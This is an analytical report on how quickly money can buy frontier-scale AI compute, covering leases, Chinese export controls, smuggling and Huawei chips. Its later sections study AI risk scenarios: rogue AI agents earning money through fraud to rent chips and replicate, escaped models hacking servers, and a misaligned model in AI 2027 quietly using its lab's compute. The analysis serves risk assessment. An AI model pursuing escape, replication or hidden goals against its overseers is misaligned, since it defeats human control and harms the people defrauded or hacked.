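The start dates in the table are the earliest public ones. The H100e figures for the three leases and the purchase costs for xAI are estimates from chip counts and prices.

| Buyer | Start | Price | H100e | First use | Full use | Besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 | March to May 2024 | About $3.4 billion for chips | 100,000 | July 2024 | September 2024 | Empty factory, gas turbines, Musk's other companies |
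| xAI, Colossus 2 (first stage) | February 2025 | About $6.6 billion | 280,000 | September or October 2025 | October 2025 | Existing building, experienced team, Nvidia's trust |
| Anthropic, from SpaceX | May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month, rising to $3.1 billion | 566,000, rising to about 1.1 million | May 2026 | July 2026; December 2026 for the larger amount | Soaring revenue, software for mixed chips, a seller with an idle site |
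| Google, from SpaceX | June 2026 | $920 million a month | About 278,000 | Between June and October 2026 | October 2026 | The world's largest stock of AI compute |
| Reflection AI, from SpaceX | June 2026 | $150 million a month | 45,000–68,000 | July 2026 | Not disclosed | Nvidia as an investor, founders from DeepMind |
| Thinking Machines, with Nvidia | March 2026 | Not disclosed | None due yet; at least 1.2 million promised | Early 2027 (target) | No date | Nvidia as an investor, a well-known founder |

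## Chinese developers as a test of money without free access to chips

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, could pay for the chips in a reference cluster every quarter. According to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, its capital spending was $7.6 billion from July to September 2026, and the computers and network for that cluster cost about $7 billion. Alibaba also has a large cloud business and staff who have trained leading models. But American law bars it from buying the best AI chips. Chinese developers are therefore a natural experiment in what money can buy when the usual sellers can't sell to them.

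Chinese developers are only loosely comparable to a newcomer elsewhere. Another customer may have reserved the chips an American startup wants, but the seller can still accept a better offer. Shipping the same chips to Alibaba without a licence is illegal, and the restriction applies to every company in China. In that respect, the Chinese record understates what a newcomer can do with money. But Chinese companies have also had four years rather than three months, and they started with their own data centers, government support and a domestic chip industry, advantages that make their record overstate what a newcomer could achieve.

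Chinese developers also have less money than their American rivals. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of China's compute shortfall would probably exist even without export controls. Still, Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, put off selling its chips abroad for this reason.

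### How the export rules developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, after some confusion about which rules still applied.

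The confusion came from a change of government. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have created a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further. BIS now considers each application to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, on its merits, where it previously presumed refusal. Shipments of a product to China are limited to half the number that American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026).

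A licensing decision of this kind can matter more than years of investment. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

Beijing has also limited purchases. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use domestic chips. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licenses existed, and blamed the US controls for this. Some of the shortage is therefore China's own choice, though it is unclear how strictly Chinese officials apply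 their limits now.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent the same chip in another country. The law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Chinese companies made heavy use of these rentals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

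BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

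Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. If a data center starts selling large amounts of compute to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence too. A data center that already had such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

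The word "significant" has a precise meaning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes:

**H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units**

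**threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

In 90 days, 760 H100s would perform about 2.4e24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, a ninth of GPT-4's training compute. The rule therefore does not affect small cloud customers but covers any training run close to frontier scale.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold or how it adds up linked sites.

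### How much compute Chinese money obtained

About 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese total at about 2.8 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic used between them at the end of 2025. Two analysts independently reached almost the same total, one from the supply of chips and the other from Chinese companies' estimated use, though the second acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong.

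Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that total, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap of more than $3 billion as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

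Legal renting abroad was probably about as large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) suggests around 670,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million. Both figures are rough because cloud companies don't publish this data.

| Compute | H100e | Reference clusters |
|---|---|---|
| All compute in China | 2.8 million | 8.6 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 2.0 (0.9–4.9) |
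| Rented abroad, spring 2026 | 670,000 to 1 million | 2.1–3.1 |
| Tencent's rental from a Japanese provider | 37,500 | 0.1 |

The known price premiums are modest. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight B200s sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. Spot rents for the same chip more than doubled in six weeks during the spring 2026 shortage. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. At that season's rent of $2.80 an hour, that would rent a chip for a little over three years. The length of Tencent's contract isn't public, but the Carnegie Endowment says many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia signed for five to seven years. If Tencent did the same, it agreed to pay less than the going rent.

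So for years the restricted companies could get large amounts of compute at bearable prices, as long as someone was still allowed, or willing, to supply it. That is encouraging for a newcomer that can wait. But many companies accumulated these totals over several years, and no single buyer is known to have assembled a frontier-scale cluster this way within three months.

The February deadline could help a newcomer more directly by freeing compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Half of that compute would equal one to one and a half reference clusters, and a buyer who decided in early December would just meet the three-month limit. However, much of the capacity is in separate buildings, and some providers will get licences to keep their customers.

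### Horinger and the supply of Huawei chips

China can build data centers and supply them with electricity far more easily than the United States can. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds and that Chinese builders can finish 100 megawatts in 12 months. A typical data center elsewhere takes 18 to 36 months. If power and money were enough, Chinese companies should be running some of the largest AI clusters in the world.

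In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment. Four buildings can supply 286 megawatts to computers, slightly more than a reference cluster built with GB200s would need. Three of the four were running by November. They looked at which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and concluded that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

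Together those chips equal about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is a quarter of a reference cluster, 7% of Colossus 2 as it stood in early November, or between 5% and 6% of the latest estimate for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The chips' inefficiency also offsets much of China's advantage in power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the operating buildings at 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with 845 watts for Colossus 2. The same page gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e, compared with around $31,000 for a reference cluster.

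That comparison deserves caution because $6.4 billion is exactly what Epoch AI's general cost model gives for 170 megawatts. The figure reflects how much power the chips need more than what Huawei paid for them. Still, ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also concludes that American data centers deliver much more computing for the money.

Huawei's total output is small too. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of an H100 and a seventh of the speed of a B300, so Huawei's chips will provide roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia's. If all 1.5 million were Ascend 950s, they would equal 750,000 H100e, about what the world's factories now produce in a week.

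More spending can't quickly change this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and export controls keep it from buying the lithography machines it would need to do so. High-bandwidth memory is another limit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Somala and Bye think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the latest curbs will make Beijing try harder to develop its own chips, but that will take years.

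Hart reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950s in Inner Mongolia. At half an H100 each, they would equal 80,000 H100s, or another quarter of a reference cluster.

### Why Chinese models are so close behind

Chinese models aren't far behind the best models, though they ought to be if frontier-scale compute were essential. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable (open-weight) model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the best public closed models by about three months.

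Three months is probably at the low end. Raschka used benchmark scores, and the gap differs by skill. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. But even a gap of nine months would be surprisingly small for a country with a tenth of the world's compute.

Better training methods explain only part of it. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a follower with less compute matches the leader's result after this lag:

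**lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(3)**

| Follower's compute | Lag needed to match the leader's result |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the leader's | 3 months |
| Half | 8 months |
| A quarter | 15 months |
| A tenth | 25 months |

By this calculation, a developer only three months behind should have needed three-quarters of the leader's training compute. Either Chinese training runs are much larger than the national total implies, or the developers are saving compute in some other way.

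China has computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, enough for several frontier runs if one developer could use a large enough share. Compute rented abroad adds perhaps a quarter to a third to that total. Horinger alone could perform about 2.5e26 FLOP in 90 days, half of Grok 4's training compute, if its chips reached 40% utilisation and worked as one cluster. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and leaves open whether the claim is plausible.

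RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. That lead would still matter a great deal, because a country needs compute to use its models widely as well as to train them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably saves the most, because it avoids some of the experiments and computing that produced the stronger model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American developers clamped down on distillation in November, just as the government restricted remote access to chips. Parekh attributes the small American lead to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and expects it to grow from between three and six months to about nine. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.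 If the lead grows during 2027, that will be evidence that rented compute and distillation mattered. Otherwise, efficiency was more important than the calculation above allows.

Because the gap is small, a newcomer content to be a few months behind doesn't need a training run. It can download Kimi and spend its money on inference, which doesn't require one large cluster. Distillation is less useful to a buyer who wants to overtake everyone, because it requires a stronger model to learn from, and no Chinese developer has yet used it to take the lead.

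### Checks on an unknown buyer in the United States or Europe

A newcomer based and owned in the United States or most of Europe doesn't face the Chinese restrictions, but it may have to prove that it isn't a front for a Chinese company. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by failing to ask. A cautious provider would turn away a company that is a month old, has billions of dollars and won't name its investors. Any order for a frontier-scale cluster is hundreds of times larger than the 760-chip threshold.

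Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that companies receiving chips in China under the January policy must screen their own customers and users for unauthorised remote access. Data center operators abroad that resell capacity will probably screen their tenants similarly.

The legal barrier is lower inside the United States. A cloud company that rents chips in Texas to an American company isn't exporting anything, and ChinaTalk argues in a companion article that the government can't know who is renting compute without a "Know Your Customer scheme". The main obstacle there is still whether the seller trusts the customer to pay.

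If a European buyer wants to install chips in Malaysia, where large sites are under construction, the exporter needs a licence that it wouldn't need for an American company. US regulations allow up to 90 days for a decision, which could use up the newcomer's entire three months.

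## What AI risk scenarios assume about buying compute

Many accounts of how AI could become dangerous involve somebody acquiring a lot of compute, though few spend long on how. The version that depends on money goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system, or a small group that controls one, becomes much better than everyone else at something valuable, such as trading or programming.
2. It uses this ability to earn or steal a large amount of money.
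3. It spends the money on compute before its rivals catch up.
4. With the compute, it trains a stronger model or runs many more copies of the one it has.
5. The added ability brings in more money, and the cycle repeats.

A slow purchase doesn't break the cycle, but it raises the amount of compute the actor must add each time. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so an actor that wants to keep its place has to multiply its own compute accordingly:

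**growth needed per cycle = 5^(length of the cycle in years)**

If renting a cluster takes three months and training takes another three, the actor needs 2.2 times as much compute in each cycle. If it fills an existing building as fast as SpaceX filled the first stage of Colossus 2, the cycle takes about 11 months and it needs 4.4 times as much. If it waits two years for off-grid power, it needs 37 times as much. Even with its money and suppliers, OpenAI increased its compute only seventeenfold in two years.

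### METR's 10,000 H100s

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a version of this cycle in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). AI agents outside human control earn money and spend it on chips to run more copies of themselves. METR thought such agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, for example by taking 5% of the proceeds of a common type of email fraud. It treated a population running on more than 10,000 H100e as dangerous and found no decisive barrier to reaching that size. Its researchers disagreed about how much the threat matters, and the scenario depends on several uncertain steps all succeeding.

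The income is consistent with the scale. Renting 10,000 H100e for a year costs $175 million at $2 an hour, and $385 million at the $4.40 that SpaceX was charging in November 2026. But an actor that saved $300 million a year from the same income would need five to ten years to pay for one frontier-scale reference run.

| Compute | H100e | Multiple of METR's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's threshold | 10,000 | 1 |
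| Reflection AI's lease, June 2026 | 45,000–68,000 | 4.5–6.8 |
| Reference cluster for a single run | 325,000 | 33 |
| OpenAI's fleet, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 174 |
| World's running chips, late 2026 | 31–41 million | 3,100–4,100 |

In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3e25 FLOP, one and a half times GPT-4's training compute and 3% of a frontier run.

METR's threat model doesn't depend on buying compute quickly, because a population of agents can grow a few servers at a time. Even a fast purchase looks feasible at this scale, since Reflection AI got at least four times as much compute within nine days of announcing its lease, during the shortage. But Reflection AI was a real company with Nvidia as an investor. Sellers that check who is paying would be much less willing to serve an AI system with no legal identity, and those checks are a bigger obstacle than the number of chips.

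### The debate over small systems

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to obtain resources and copy itself without help. In a forum exchange on the subject, one side argued that such a system could easily get small amounts of compute, because anyone can buy or rent GPUs "from tons of different places". One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before.

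The participants also estimated how many servers a large model would need. One guessed that its parameters might take up 5 terabytes, which would fit on eight to twelve of these servers. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, renting them would cost $1.5 million to $2.3 million a year. The servers would not need the fast network of a training cluster. For a 10-terabyte model spread over 20 servers, one participant calculated that an ordinary data center connection would limit the chips to 20–25% of their peak speed, and called the result borderline.

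These servers are easier to find in some months than in others. Eight were hard to find in April 2026, but by early December startups were trying to sublet spare ones.

Skeptics pointed to "the huge compute penalty" that rogue AI systems would face. To stay relevant, these systems would have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far fewer chips. The people who argued that the threat was real accepted most of this. One of them explicitly said they were not claiming that rogue AI systems could get 5% of the world's GPUs. Today, that share would be 1.8 million H100 equivalents, about the size of OpenAI's fleet a year ago.

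The disagreement was about what would happen if the labs slowed down. If they stopped to deal with a safety problem, AI systems outside their control might carry on and overtake them. With 10,000 H100e, those systems would need eight years to complete the reference run. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, they would finish soonest by waiting about two years and then training for about 11 months, almost three years in total. Much of that improvement comes from the labs that would have stopped, so it may take even longer. But an actor with 100,000 H100e could finish the same run in about ten months, and a pause of that length is easy to imagine.

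### Orders that suppliers must expect

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a frequent forum writer on AI hardware, considered a much larger purchase, a training system of 30,000 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips, ready in early 2027. It would cost about $150 billion. Three or four months of use would be worth about $15 billion, but somebody would have to pay for the whole system. Nvidia and its suppliers would also have to expect the order months or years ahead so that they could build factories for it, and they might doubt that the money would arrive. Even if AI progress were extremely fast, Nesov wrote, "money won't be able to speed it up that much" within months.

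This objection seems right for an order of $150 billion, which is more than Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. It is weaker for a reference cluster, whose computers and network cost about $7 billion. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to its suppliers to meet expected demand, so an extra $7 billion would no longer surprise them, though other customers would still be ahead in the queue.

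Another forum argument doesn't depend on manufacturing more chips. The world already has far more chips than any one training system uses, though less than a hundred times as many. If a very capable AI system could earn more from those chips than their present users do, it could outbid them all. Anthropic makes a little over $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, so an AI system that made $10 per dollar of compute could easily afford to buy out Anthropic's contracts. It could get most of the world's AI compute from just five companies, which own 71% of it according to Epoch AI. However, each of the five could refuse, and all of them would like to have such a system for themselves. The argument also assumes that the actor has an enormous lead in ability before the purchase, but the purchase was supposed to explain how the actor gets that lead.

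### Compute in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is probably the best-known detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its leading developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, is already building the world's largest data centers when the story begins. The company's compute grows along the existing trend, without any sudden purchase.

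In AI 2027, AI systems have made algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, ten times faster by June 2027, but "Compute is only scaling at the normal speed". Because algorithms and compute each account for about half of AI progress, overall progress is only about five times faster. OpenBrain therefore stops launching giant new training runs and keeps improving its existing model.

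*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the numbers behind the scenario. It projects that the world's compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share about 1.5-fold a year, so the leader's own compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. The leader would then have 15% to 20% of the world total at the end of 2027. Twenty months after publication, parts of the scenario can be compared with what has happened.

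| | Scenario | Record or current forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million H100e sold |
| China's share of compute, 2026 | 12% | About 10% |
| Leading developer's power, 2026 | 6 GW | 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by year-end |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
| Largest finished training run, autumn 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 8e26 to 1.6e27 FLOP, speculative |

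The 5–6 gigawatt figure comes from outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May. OpenAI expected to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Dean forecasts that the leader will have 10 at the end of that year. So the labs' total compute has grown about as the scenario assumed, through ordinary contracts and construction.

The training runs seem to have been smaller than Dean forecast. Dean's 4e27 figure covers 40% of the leader's fleet over about eight months, while the estimate for GPT-6 Astra assumes 90 days on the disclosed chips. This difference in counting explains part of the gap, but OpenAI also appears to have given its largest run a smaller share of its fleet than Dean expected.

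In the scenario, governments cause the sudden jumps in compute. In mid-2026, China begins merging its AI companies' research and sends over 80% of new chips to a single zone beside a nuclear power plant. By February 2027, the zone holds 40% of the country's AI compute. Nothing like this is visible yet. Huawei's Horinger campus, one of China's largest AI sites, had only about 3% of the country's compute in November 2026.

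The American government draws up a similar plan in August 2027. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Based on Dean's forecast of the world total, the increase would be 24 million H100e, about 40 times what Anthropic had rented from SpaceX by July 2026.

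No buyer could get that much compute in a few months at any price discussed so far. A government might be able to seize it, because American companies hold 70% of the world's compute in the scenario and a few large owners hold most of it. The physical handover could be quick, since SpaceX handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic within weeks. But the owners would surely go to court, and there is no precedent for a seizure on this scale, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess about politics.

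Agent-2, an AI system in the scenario, could also probably survive outside the company if it escaped. It would get compute by breaking into servers. Some readers have proposed a variant in which escaped copies rent compute with criminal income. This variant is close to METR's threat model and has the same limits on scale.

### Later scenarios

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. The group expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive in 2030 unless the United States and China act decisively. Its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan "a wish list, a positive vision". Under the plan, governments would audit the sites that hold AI chips and direct new chips to those sites, so money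 alone would no longer be enough to get a large cluster.

Governments already do a little of this through export licences, but deciding where every new chip goes would be a much larger undertaking.

In a discussion of the plan, one commenter noted that a project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage as long as the official projects had far more. If governments dismantled the chip industry instead, the same 100,000 GPUs might matter a great deal. How much compute counts as dangerous depends on how much everyone else has, so a fixed threshold like METR's 10,000 H100e will soon be too low or too high.

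Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* treats compute as a source of political leverage. It argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that "already owns a meaningful share of global AI compute". By this argument, a region must own the compute before a dispute begins. That fits the lead times for power and construction, but the forecast draws heavily on Dean's, so the two aren't independent evidence.

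A forum scenario, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, sets the tightest limits on what money can do. After a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory, and getting more compute becomes "a game of severely diminishing returns". The American president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use. The long shortage is realistic if one accepts the invasion, because TSMC is dominant and a new factory takes years to build.

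### How much one company can hold

Some forecasts assume that a single developer can keep increasing its share of the world's chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one company may own 10% to 40% of all data center AI chips at any time. It concludes that chip production probably won't stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, partly because the major companies can keep "capturing large fractions of the AI chip stock".

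For the chips running in late 2026, this range works out to 3.6 to 14 million H100e, or 11 to 44 reference clusters. The estimate describes what an established company can hold after years of investment, so it doesn't show that the market could easily supply a newcomer. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, well inside the range, and got there partly by designing its own chips.

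The estimate also concerns ownership, which is a poor measure of the compute AI developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave the same range, based on a single study.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about chips and power. It cautioned that developers may not spend the hundreds of billions of dollars an expansion requires, even if it is technically possible. The large cloud companies have since removed much of that doubt, with projected capital spending of $770 billion in 2026. None of this work addresses how quickly a company without chips could join them.

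### Running copies

An AI system that is already very capable may not need a frontier training run. It can instead run more copies of itself on chips in many separate buildings. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of a very large model on 400,000 H100 equivalents, 6% of its fleet. Each copy produces 230 tokens a second, around 20 times the speed of human thought.

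Dean assumes special chips for this work, with twice as much memory bandwidth per H100e as an ordinary H100. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it largely determines how fast a model can write. The leader's 400,000 H100e therefore do the work of 800,000 ordinary H100s, and an actor at METR's threshold could run:

**300,000 copies × (10,000 ÷ 800,000) = 3,750 copies**

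If working faster could fully make up for having fewer workers, these copies would do as much thinking as 75,000 people. They would be a formidable workforce for fraud, hacking or legitimate software work, and an actor could probably rent the chips to run them within three months.

Improving AI is harder, because researchers need chips for experiments. In Dean's forecast, the leader uses just 6% of its fleet to run AI researchers, because running more would only leave fewer chips for experiments. Experiments take another 14%, nearly a million H100e. An actor with 10,000 H100e could run thousands of AI researchers but would have very few chips for their experiments. The scenario's Chinese developer has a similar problem after it steals Agent-2. Its model is nearly up to date, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute.

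### Using a company's compute

An AI system inside a leading lab already runs on one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips. In the scenario AI 2027, a model called Agent-4 has goals that conflict with those of its developer, OpenBrain, but doesn't try to leave the data center. AI 2027 implies that it has no reason to leave, since as long as OpenBrain trusts it, the company gives it more responsibility and lets it design its own successor.

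This is the most serious objection to any argument that slow purchases make AI safe. The compute market does not limit this route, because the AI system spends no money and signs no contract. A company can also move its own chips between uses in weeks. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and could in principle have switched much of that to research, though it would have lost a lot of revenue.

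The limits are the company's trust and the approval of the people who control the budget. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4, and the company's safety team wants to stop using it. Counting chips doesn't show how well a lab would detect such a problem.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. The Google DeepMind researchers put the historical rate at a doubling of effective compute every eight months, and saw no clear reason for it to change as long as compute and data keep growing. At that rate, METR's 10,000 H100e would be enough to train a model as good as today's frontier, in 90 days, after about 40 months:

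**325,000 ÷ 10,000 = 32.5, or about five doublings; 5 × 8 months = 40 months**

If AI systems made research on algorithms ten times faster, as in the scenario's June 2027, the wait would shrink to four months. But *AI 2027* expects diminishing returns. In one illustration, it supposes that AI systems speed up research a hundredfold and guesses that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 might halve five to ten times before levelling off. Five halvings would be just about enough here.

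But the faster research in the scenario depends on OpenBrain's enormous experiment budget. Even with that budget, 300,000 AI copies thinking at 50 times human speed make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because they have too few chips for their experiments. A small actor would more likely have to copy such discoveries than make them. If the discoveries leaked or were published, every larger competitor could use them too.

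### Patience

Whether compute can be bought on short notice matters only if an actor needs it quickly. With a year or two, a buyer can place orders, sign contracts and build a record with suppliers, and even a young company like Thinking Machines can get a place in Nvidia's queue.

Waiting works best for an actor with a fixed goal, such as running a certain number of copies, because chips keep getting cheaper, but it works badly for one that wants the largest machine. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus, cost $7 billion. On those trends, the leader in December 2026 would be five times as powerful as Colossus and cost around $23 billion. Colossus 2, at nearly 1.5 million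 H100e, is more than seven times as powerful as Colossus.

An actor that waits for chips may also lose the advantage that earned its money. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and the best downloadable model of December 2026 is about three months behind the best public closed models. An AI system that earns a fortune from unmatched abilities would have perhaps that long before others could do the same work. If its chips take two years to arrive, it will have to pay for them while competing with equally capable rivals, unless it earned enough at the start.
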